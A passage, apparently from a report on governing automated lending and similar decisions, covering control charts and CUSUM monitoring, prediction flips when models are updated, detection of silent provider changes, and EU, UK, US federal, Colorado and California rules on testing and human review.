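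This limit is slow to detect moderate changes. If the true error rate rises to 7%, the chart gives an alarm in only about 14% of months. The average wait is seven months, and there is a 16% chance of no alarm in a year. Over seven months, the lender would use almost 1,200 extra wrong figures, at a cost of about $1.2 million. But false alarms would come only about once in 40 years.

Such charts began in manufacturing, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes. A false alarm that stops a production line is expensive, but one at the lender takes only a few days of an analyst's time. A limit of two standard deviations, or 7.2%, would therefore suit this lender much better. It would detect the rise after about two months on average and give a false alarm every two to three years. The lender could instead keep the three-sigma limit and check more cases, but it would need to check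 about 1,900 a month for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the first month.

### Adding up small signs

An ordinary control chart judges each month separately, so a long run of slightly bad months may never trigger it. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward:

*C*_t = max(0, *C*_(t−1) + *y*_t − *k*)

Here, *y*_t is the number of standard deviations by which the rate in month *t* exceeds the normal rate. The allowance *k* is usually half the rise that the chart should detect quickly. The chart gives an alarm when the sum *C*_t passes a limit *h*.

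With the common values *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the lender subtracts 22 from each month's number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it becomes negative. The lender investigates when the total passes 22. At 28 errors a month, the total goes from 6 to 12, 18 and 24, so the lender investigates in the fourth month, although no month came near 34 errors.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average time to an alarm for both kinds of chart. The error rates in the first column are approximate conversions of its figures into the lender's terms.

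| Lender's true error rate | Rise in standard deviations | Ordinary chart (months) | CUSUM (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 5.5% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 6.1% | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 7.2% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 8.3% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative chart has its greatest advantage with small, lasting changes, while the ordinary chart detects large jumps slightly faster. An organisation can run both. Starting the cumulative chart's sum at half its limit makes it more sensitive at first. The chart then detects a rise of one standard deviation in an average of 6.4 months instead of 10.4, with barely any more false alarms. The lender could reset the sum this way after every release, when a new fault is most likely.

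How high to set the limit depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed or late detections. *KAISEN* (2026) tested cumulative charts on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, with an artificial shift in each of 48 runs. Doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the charts detected 38 shifts instead of 41 and took about twice as long on average to detect them.

Keeping a separate chart for each group of applicants produces more false alarms. With 20 groups and a two-sigma limit on each, the lender would get at least one false alarm in almost half of all months, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. A wider limit makes sense for the group charts, even though it delays the detection of real changes.

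### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Staff can check an income figure on the day the model reads it, but a lender has to wait a year for the full result of a repayment prediction. Du Pisanie and colleagues say a default usually means three missed payments within 12 months. If version B went wrong in January, the lender would decide another 100,000 applications before it had a full year of outcomes for that month's loans.

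The lender can spot problems sooner by tracking early missed payments than by waiting for defaults. It makes about 6,500 loans a month under version A. If 1.5% of borrowers normally miss a payment in their first three months, it expects about 98 such cases from each month's loans, and 163 would be a clear warning. This measure is useful only as long as it predicts default. If the lender starts to let new borrowers skip their first payment, it can no longer compare new counts with old ones.

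Lenders also have to compare loans at the same age. When a lender grows quickly, the share of its loans in default falls because many borrowers have not had time to default. Tracking each month's new loans as a separate group avoids this distortion.

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a new version can look better than it is. On the test set, 5.1% of the people version A approved defaulted, compared with 2.0% of those version B approved. After switching from A to B, the lender would see a steep fall in its chart of defaults, but the chart would omit the additional 1,000 creditworthy people whom version B refuses each year.

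The random approvals described earlier provide some of the missing outcomes. Suppose 2,000 applicants a year score just below the threshold and the lender approves 100 of them at random, so that each represents 20 applicants. If 22 default, the lender can estimate that 440 of the 2,000 would have defaulted, with a 95% interval from about 300 to 620. The lender breaks even at 400 defaults, which falls within that interval, so it could not tell from one year's sample whether its threshold is too high. It might be able to tell from several years' samples if conditions stayed the same.

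### Outcomes that the organisation changes

A correct warning can prevent the event it predicts. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the patient's record may show no sepsis, and the alert then counts as a false alarm.

The lender would have this problem if it used a model to find existing borrowers in difficulty. Suppose the model correctly gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 30% risk of default. Staff phone some of them and offer lower payments, and 180 default instead of 300. An analyst who compared predictions with outcomes would conclude that the model overstates the risk. If the developers then lowered its estimates to 18%, staff would make fewer calls and more borrowers would default.

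Looking only at borrowers whom nobody phoned does not solve the problem, because staff choose whom to phone. Suppose half of the 1,000 borrowers have large debts, and staff phone 80% of them but only 20% of the rest. The borrowers not phoned are then 100 with large debts and 400 with small ones. If 40 of the 100 and 80 of the 400 default, the default rate is 24%. That is still too low, because the same rates in the two halves of the full group would give 30%.

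*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes a cumulative-sum chart that corrects for this by weighting each person who did not get the intervention by one divided by their chance of not getting it. The 40 defaults among borrowers with large debts count five times each and the 80 others count 1.25 times each, which gives 300 defaults out of 1,000, the correct 30%. Before using this method, the lender must study how staff choose whom to phone once the model is in use. The method fails if staff act on something they do not record, such as how worried a borrower sounded.

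*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that monitoring can sometimes work without this correction, for example when the bias stays constant over time. The level on the chart is then wrong, but a change in it is still a real signal. However, the method has less power to detect a decline if doctors treat most of the patients for whom the model has become worse.

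Withholding the intervention from a randomly chosen group would give the clearest answer. That may be acceptable for a phone call about a loan, at least if borrowers can still ask for help themselves, but not for treatment of suspected sepsis.

### New mistakes in a better version

A new version changes the scores too, and its average can hide much of the change. Version B is more accurate than version A, but it gets 25 of the 1,000 test loans wrong that version A got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such cases negative flips and measure them as a share of all cases:

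negative flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / *N*

Version B's negative flip rate is 2.5%. Its positive flip rate is 4.0%, from the 40 loans that only version B gets right, and the difference between the two rates is its gain of 1.5 points. Over a year, version B would wrongly decide about 2,500 applications that version A would have decided correctly. Based on the test set, about 2,000 of these would be refusals of people who would repay, and 500 would be loans to people who would default. Because the sample is small, the yearly total could be from about 1,700 to 3,700.

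Most of these applicants will never know that another version would have treated them differently. But a customer who repaid one loan and is then refused another, despite having the same income and a clean record, has good reason to complain. Reviewers who have learned version A's typical mistakes will also have to learn the new version's.

Yan and colleagues showed that flips occur even when accuracy doesn't improve. They compared two image-recognition models with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of the images, but they differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one model with the other would introduce new mistakes on 5.2% of the images.

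Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised a new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with a larger penalty on examples the old model got right. In one test this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of several models cut the rate further, to 1.70%, but required about 15 times as many parameters.

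Later work found the same problem in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips in updates with smaller gains. Its method adds a small trained component that keeps the new model closer to the old one. The component cut negative flips by about 41% in one update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2, where accuracy had hardly changed, but slightly increased them in an update of Microsoft's Phi with a gain of eight points.

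Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined six updates of small models that anyone can download. When Qwen3 replaced Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and only 31 of 1,196 right answers became wrong.

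Sheng and Lu's 29% figure for multiple-choice questions is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. Yan and colleagues' definition divides by all questions, here 3,000, which gives about 12%. The old model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so some of its right answers were probably lucky guesses that almost any update would have changed.

Flips are harder to count when a model's output is random. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model version every question ten times and looked for changes too large to be chance. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Of the questions that could show a change in either direction, the newer version was reliably better on 47% and reliably worse on 39%. Law was among the subjects where it did worse. Comparing only one answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25%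 of the unchanged questions. The lender therefore needs repeated runs to count flips in its statement reader, but only one run for its repayment model.

Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs that a case will flip, such as low confidence scores from the new model, and found none that worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three examples, because the old model also brought back mistakes that the new one had corrected.

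For now, the most useful step is to read the flips before release. If 15 of the 20 good borrowers whom version B newly refuses were self-employed, the approver would want to know why. The gate could also have a separate limit for the most harmful flips, since a single limit would count a wrongly refused mortgage the same as a wrongly granted small loan.

### When a provider changes the model

An organisation that rents a language model may get a new version without choosing it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) began the debate about such changes by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

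Critics objected that the tests measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Half of the numbers in the test were prime, and the June version called 99.7% of all of them composite, usually without the step-by-step working that the prompt requested, so in effect it was no longer checking them. On a test with only composite numbers, the same habit would have earned an almost perfect score. For programming, Chen and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the output ran directly, so correct code could count as a failure if it had extra formatting around it.

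The criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but organisations still have reason to retest. If an organisation's software runs the model's code automatically, a formatting change breaks the software however good the code is. The answers also changed more than chance would explain. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version twice and found that its answers disagreed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. On another mathematics task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June.

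However, the two versions had different dates in their names, so comparing them doesn't show whether models change unannounced. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and looked for such changes directly. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models, and recorded the probabilities each model gave its possible first words. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages over 24 hours with those over the previous 24 hours.

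Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which several companies host. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including a dated version of GPT-4o, but the observation time was short enough that the true rate could still be about 0.4 changes per endpoint a year. They could not confirm what had changed. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two did not answer.

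The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for hourly runs of a small multiple-choice test. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace return the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this limit by searching for inputs on which even a tiny change in the model strongly affects the output. Its test on 131 endpoints needed only the text of the answers. Neither method shows whether a change makes the model worse at the customer's task, so an alarm should trigger a test on that task.

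Some changes do matter to users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its October tests of ChatGPT-5 with another benchmark team's August results for a model of the same name. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery outweighed helpful ones such as pushing back by about ten to one. In October, the helpful behaviours outweighed the harmful ones. Different people ran the two tests, which could explain part of the gap, but GPT-4o's results were about the same both times.

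A dated model name reduces this risk without removing it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a provider's routine operations can change the configuration behind a dated name while the provider still regards it as the same model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) therefore proposes that customers run their own gate and block an update that fails it. Blocking an update works only if the old version remains available. If the provider replaces a model in place, the lender can only stop using it, so the lender should negotiate notice of changes and a period in which both versions run. It also needs a way to process bank statements without that provider.

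### Keeping a series comparable

A score can fall because the model got worse, the cases got harder or the test got stricter. To tell these causes apart, the lender can score a fixed set of cases and a fresh random sample every month.

| Fixed set | Fresh sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No change large enough to detect |
| Steady | Worse | The applicants or their documents have changed |
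| Worse | Worse | The model or its software has changed |
| Worse | Steady | The model has changed on cases that are now rare |

On the fixed set, an unchanged version B of the repayment model must get the same 915 loans right every time. A single different answer means that somebody has altered the software or the data. The statement reader's score varies between runs, so the lender first has to measure that variation by running the same version twice. Kaplan calls this a null test and recommends stating the smallest change that the measurement can detect. With 1,000 statements and the variation assumed earlier, two runs of an unchanged reader would usually differ by no more than 1.2 points, so the lender should not react to a smaller change.

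A fixed test set also becomes less informative over time. Microsoft's *Track quality over time* recommends rerunning the same prompts but adding harder, realistic ones once the model always passes. Harder prompts help find new weaknesses, but the old ones should stay in the set to detect when the model starts failing them. The lender can report the old and new cases as separate series.

When one test replaces another, the lender should run both on the same version at least once. If the statement reader scores 90% on the old test and 86% on the new one, the four-point gap comes from the tests. A later version that scores 88% on the new test has improved by two points, but a chart that joined the two series would show a fall from 90% to 88%. The lender can't safely correct this by subtracting four points from all the old scores, because the gap between the tests might be larger or smaller for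 other versions.

The lender needs a similar overlap when it changes the model judge. It can keep 500 old refusal letters and have both judges grade them. If the old judge passes 440 and the new one passes 410, the drop from 88% to 82% comes entirely from the change of judge, because the letters are the same. If the judges disagree on 50 letters, people can grade those 50 to find out which judge is better. The lender should also have its current judge regrade the stored letters every month, since a provider may change the judge without notice.

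Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still detect drift, because its biases cancel out if they stay the same before and after a change. This is only partly true, because the judge can understate the change. The judge described earlier passes 95% of good letters and 20% of bad ones. If the share of good letters falls by 10 points, from 90% to 80%, its pass rate falls by only 7.5 points, from 87.5% to 80%. As Kaplan acknowledges, a change that involves only errors the judge cannot detect would not affect its scores at all.

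Test settings have to match those in live use. Kaplan trained a small language model on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to safety questions looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice had been harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The experiment covered only two small models, but it gives a good reason to repeat the tests if someone shortens a model's reasoning to save money. In an earlier trial across seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found that two clearly shifted while the overall score did not move.

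### Deciding beforehand what an alarm leads to

The lender should write down how it will respond to poor results, and who is responsible for each response, before it starts tracking, because it is easy to find reasons to dismiss the figures after a bad month. The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model that no longer performs as expected, but it leaves the performance thresholds to each bank and does not cover generative AI. The lender's rules might look like this.

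| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| An input shifts, or more new borrowers miss early payments | An analyst finds the cause and estimates the effect on decisions |
| Audited errors pass a control limit | Staff investigate within a week and check more cases of the affected type |
| Someone changes the model, prompt, threshold, data feed or provider version | The new combination goes through the whole release gate |
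| A hard failure occurs, or more than 6.5% of automated income figures for one statement type are wrong | The lender stops automating those cases |

The 6.5% threshold comes from the lender's planted-error test, which showed that human review is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong figure is above that level. The lender can start sending one type of statement to reviewers for a few weeks once its best estimate exceeds the threshold, even if part of the confidence interval is below it, because this step costs little and is easy to reverse. Permanently replacing the model should require stronger evidence.

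A plan for withdrawal also has to account for the extra manual review. If the lender stopped automating statements entirely, its reviewers would have to handle 100,000 a year instead of 40,000. The rules should specify which cases reviewers would take first and how long the others may wait.

Going back to version A helps only if version B caused the problem. If the economy has changed, version A may be just as wrong, and the lender would do better to raise its threshold or send more cases to manual review while it collects new outcomes. Retraining automatically is also risky, because the retrained model would learn mostly from people the lender had approved and would introduce new negative flips. The retrained model is a new version and has to pass the gate, whether or not the law treats the change as a significant modification.

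## What testing, review and monitoring do laws require?

Most laws on high-impact decisions give a person some role, and a few require testing or monitoring. Hardly any specify how accurate a model must be or how many of its errors a reviewer must catch. Some well-known rules are only advisory, and others have not taken effect yet. Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is already law, but its duties for most high-risk uses start in December 2027.

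In the table, GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Before use | At each decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Law since 2018 | Nothing in this article | Meaningful human role, unless an exception applies | Human intervention and a way to contest, under most exceptions |
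| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Law, but most listed uses have until December 2027 | Tests against thresholds set beforehand | People who can understand and override the system | Monitoring plan |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Law since 5 February 2026 | Nothing in these articles | Meaningful human role or safeguards | Human intervention and a way to contest, if automated |
| M-25-21, US federal agencies | Binding on agencies, with a deadline of 3 April 2026 | Tests, impact assessment, independent review | Suitable human oversight | Monitoring, human review, appeal |
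| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Law from 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Notice, but no test | Extra duties if a score influences the decision | Explanation, and human review on request |
| California privacy regulations | Law from 1 January 2027 | Notice | Extra duties if no person is really involved | Human appeal, unless people could opt out |
| SR 26-2, US banks | Advice | Validation | Nothing specific | Monitoring |
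| FDA change control plans | Optional, but binding once authorised | Tests for future updates | Nothing specific | Each update has to pass those tests |

### Testing before use

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a release gate. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, includes among high-risk uses software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can prevent people from getting a loan. Before such a system goes into use, its provider has to test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The provider also has to make sure the system reaches an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. A lender that builds its own model is the provider. For credit and hiring, providers generally assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to approve the thresholds first.

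These duties were due to start in August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for most listed uses, partly because the technical standards that would explain how to meet them were late. Until then, the GDPR is the main protection for people who apply for loans or jobs in the EU. It requires organisations to assess the risks to people before automating such decisions, but it does not require a performance test.

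OMB memorandum M-25-21 already applies, but only to US federal agencies. Before deploying a high-impact use of AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. If a vendor won't reveal its model, the agency can send the system test cases and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The first method is safer because a vendor that holds the test data can also train on it. The memorandum encourages agencies that buy AI to check for vendors training on test data.

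The agency also has to write an impact assessment that, among other things, compares the expected benefits with the existing process. Amsterdam found this comparison hard to make for Smart Check. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People must be able to opt out where possible. OMB does not define "limited", so a trial like Amsterdam's, with nearly 1,600 real applications, might qualify.

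Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in an inventory covering 2025, so we can't tell from it how many met the deadline. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a refused applicant can't sue an agency for breaking it. Enforcement depends mostly on OMB, which can demand reports, and on outsiders who read the waiver summaries agencies must publish.

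In 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7, its guidance for banks, with SR 26-2, which supervisors can't enforce. If the lender were a large bank, SR 26-2 would cover its repayment model but not the language model that reads bank statements, because the guidance excludes generative AI. The bank would still do well to test both models to the same standard, since a misread income can do as much harm as a wrong score.

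Colorado's law doesn't require any testing. Developers have to tell the organisations that use their models about intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, but a developer that has tested little will know of few limitations to disclose. A lender that builds a model only for its own use does not count as a developer, so it does not have this duty. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the law as narrower than the 2024 act it replaced, which never took effect.

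### Human involvement in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying only on automated processing to assess someone's behaviour.

Under the GDPR, an organisation may automate a significant decision about a person only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision, so a lender that wants to refuse people automatically needs one of these exceptions. To use the contract exception, it has to show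 that automation is necessary, which is harder than showing that it is cheaper.

An employee's single click does not take a decision outside Article 22's rule on "solely" automated decisions, according to 2017 guidelines from European data protection authorities, which state that a "token review" is not enough. The guidelines are not law, but they show how regulators interpret it. They also treat Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change that interpretation.

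The EU's highest court extended the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose score a bank had used to decide on a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's step counted, the bureau could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could point to the employee who signed the refusal.

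The court did not say how often a bank must follow a score for this to apply. A low override rate would not settle the question, so a regulator would need to see how staff reached their decisions.

The AI Act will add more detailed duties. Providers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems will have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Training against automation bias has a mixed record, so awareness alone is a weak remedy. The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face. Two people will generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

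### Uber's €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL. The case began in 2020 with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

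The authority objected to Uber's software temporarily blocking drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare, and blocking drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. The authority found that no person had taken part in these decisions, which could suddenly leave a driver without income.

Uber disputes much of this and plans to appeal. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated an account automatically. Uber said its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

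The resulting figure of about €6.5 million per driver is misleading. The case also covers fraud suspensions, and the events took place from 2018 to 2022. The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, not the drivers' losses. Uber's stronger argument is its factual claim about permanent deactivations, which its records from the time should be able to settle.

The right to dispute a suspension is a weaker defence because it gives drivers a remedy without involving a person in the original decision. For other organisations, the case is a clear warning against having no reviewer. It gives much less guidance on how good a reviewer has to be, because the authority found that there was no review at all. The appeal could take years, and Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse such fines.

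### The choice in British law

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, an organisation may make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond to it and contest it, and gives them access to human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. These rules do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

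The lender therefore has two lawful options for refusals, with very different results. In the earlier example, reviewing every refusal cost $440,000 a year. Reviewers reversed 60% of version A's 6,000 wrong refusals, so 3,600 good applicants got their loans.

Suppose instead that the lender refuses people automatically, and 5% of them ask for a human review. It now pays only $22,000, but just 300 of the 6,000 wrongly refused applicants ask, and 180 get a loan. Even if good applicants were three times as likely to ask, only 540 would get a loan. The lender should therefore not assume that a right to review corrects most of its errors. Review on request does have one advantage, which is that reviewing every refusal leads to more loans to people who default.

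An organisation may also choose the first option on paper but not carry it out. The ICO found that some employers' managers hardly looked at low-scoring candidates. Those employers owed the candidates the safeguards for automated decisions.

### Scores that reviewers have seen in Colorado

Colorado's law covers a model that "materially influences" a decision on a loan, a job, health care or a similar matter, even if a person makes that decision. The model's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. An organisation could try to avoid the law by arguing that its staff looked at a score but did not rely on it.

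Rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 make this argument harder to make. The rules presume that a model's score, rank or recommendation about a person had a material influence on a decision if the organisation reviewed it before or during that decision (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently examined substantial information other than the score, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the organisation can probably rebut it with records of the manager's review. It cannot rebut the presumption if the manager simply hires the top candidate on a ranked list.

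The presumption only decides whether the law covers the model. It does not mean that the decision was wrong or discriminatory.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for the October draft of the presumption to be narrowed to match the statute. The Chamber has a point, because the statute requires an effect on the outcome, and a reviewer may see a score that doesn't affect the decision. But only the organisation knows how its reviewers work. If the state had to prove influence in each case, an employer that kept no notes would be the hardest to challenge.

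Decisions that departed from the model's output are a less helpful item on the list of evidence, because an organisation may be tempted to push staff to override the model more often just to collect them. A judgement that the reviewer recorded before seeing the score would be better evidence.

California's new privacy regulations, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover only models that replace human decision-making. Under the test Zweifel-Keegan describes, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter meets these conditions, the employer's tool falls outside California's rules. In Colorado, the law applies by default because the same recruiter has seen the score, and the employer has to argue that it is exempt.

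Where California's rules apply, a business has to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. An exception covers some tools that only assess whether a candidate can do the job, if they work for that purpose and do not discriminate unlawfully. An employer needs test results to show this, but the exception sets no minimum score.

### Colorado's enforcement is on hold

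It is unclear when Colorado will enforce its law. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department joined the case. The department argues that a duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. According to Chambers, the state agreed to pause enforcement, and the pause also covers the law that replaced the 2024 act.

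Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request. Counting from 19 November, the request would be due by 17 December, but Staney describes the rules as adopted and not yet final, so the period may start later.

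Even after the pause, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general's office also told businesses that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The delay would have given companies time to train reviewers, but people turned down by automated decisions would have gone another year without the new rights.

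### Review after a refusal

If a covered model contributed to a refusal, Colorado gives the organisation 30 days to explain the decision and the model's role in it. The applicant can then ask for more information, which is due within 15 days, or for a human review. The organisation has to confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. A lender can use the notice that federal credit law already requires if it also includes the information Colorado requires.

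The Colorado General Assembly requires the reviewer to have training, authority to change the decision and enough information about the model's purpose, limits and main factors. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not default to the model's output. The adopted rules also prohibit AI from assisting with the review. At the lender, someone would therefore have to work out the applicant's income from the original bank statements. This avoids the risk of copying the model's mistake, but the reviewer also loses any help the model could have given.

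However, organisations must offer a review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that a $20 review is too expensive for a loan that earns $15, even if the refusal leaves the applicant without a car to get to work.

OMB requires US federal agencies to offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies can extend an existing appeals process to cover decisions made with AI. This saves money and keeps the process familiar to applicants, but an appeals officer who has only judged human decisions may not know how the model fails. OMB's memorandum requires training for the people who operate the AI, and agencies would be wise to train appeals officers too.

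### Monitoring and updates

Under the AI Act, a provider will have to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as the system is in use. M-25-21 requires monitoring that can detect changes in the system, its data or the way people use it. Neither rule sets a monitoring schedule or a threshold for raising an alarm. A lender's repayment records omit the creditworthy people it refused, so its monitoring plan should state which errors the data can't show and how the lender will look for them.

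Laws differ most on when an update requires a new test. OMB defines a "significant modification" as a change that alters a system's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation become misleading. Replacing version A with version B would probably qualify, because anyone relying on version A's figures would expect 4,000 false approvals a year instead of 1,500. Lowering version B's threshold just enough to approve two more good borrowers in the test set probably would not qualify.

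The definition is hard to apply in practice because an agency may not know whether an update makes its old results misleading until it has tested the update. Testing every change, as the lender's own rules require, is safer.

Colorado requires developers to notify the organisations that use their models about updates likely to affect results in a relevant way. This would help because some providers change their models without notice. But the duty applies only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the model for high-impact decisions. If the lender builds its statement reader on a general-purpose language model, the model's provider may not have to notify it of updates, so the lender still has to negotiate notice in its contract.

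The FDA has the most developed system for updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what results an update has to reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again to release an update that reaches those results. It can't use this route for an update that fails the tests or goes beyond the plan. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't trigger a new one.

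This prevents the manufacturer from lowering its threshold after a disappointing result, as a company can with an internal gate. It also means that someone outside the company has examined the threshold. The protection still depends on what the plan measures. A plan for a sepsis model that required only an AUC of 0.80 would have accepted version 2 of Epic's model at all four health systems in the 2026 study, including the one where its alerts caught 42% of all sepsis cases.

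### Pass marks, runs and detection rates

None of the general rules sets a passing score. This is sensible, because the right threshold depends on the consequences of errors and on the people being assessed. Suppose a law required 90% accuracy for all lending models. Where 97% of applicants repay, a lender could comply by approving everybody. Where only 80% repay, the law might block a useful model that was 89% accurate. The AI Act instead makes providers choose measures and thresholds in advance. This is better, but a provider can still choose a threshold it knows its model will meet.

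The rules also don't specify how many cases or runs a test needs. None of them limits the number of attempts, so a regulator who sees only the successful run could mistake a lucky pass for solid evidence.

The laws describe the conditions human reviewers should work in, such as training, time and authority, but don't require any particular result. Suppose the lender's reviewers met all these conditions but caught only 10% of the statement reader's errors, instead of the 60% in its planted-error test, and still wrongly changed 2% of correct figures. Of the 8,800 wrong figures they see in a year, they would correct 880, but they would also introduce 624 new errors. The lender would pay $800,000 to remove a net 256 errors, and its review could still count as meaningful in Colorado or California.

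Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring each organisation to report its thresholds, the number of cases and attempts, the confidence intervals and the measured detection rate of its reviewers. They would not have to set the same threshold for everyone. Small organisations would find this reporting expensive, so it would make sense to start with decisions that affect many people or are hard to reverse.

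A state can also set a specific pass mark, as Utah did by requiring 95% agreement with physicians in its acne pilot. But the first stage covers only 100 patients, and the state would need 95% agreement across about 140 to be confident that the true rate is at least 90%.

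## What records let an outsider check a decision later?

An outsider can check an old decision only if the organisation kept enough records to reconstruct it. This audit trail has to cover the approval of the model as well as the individual case, because a mistake at either stage can lead to a wrong refusal.

### One refused loan

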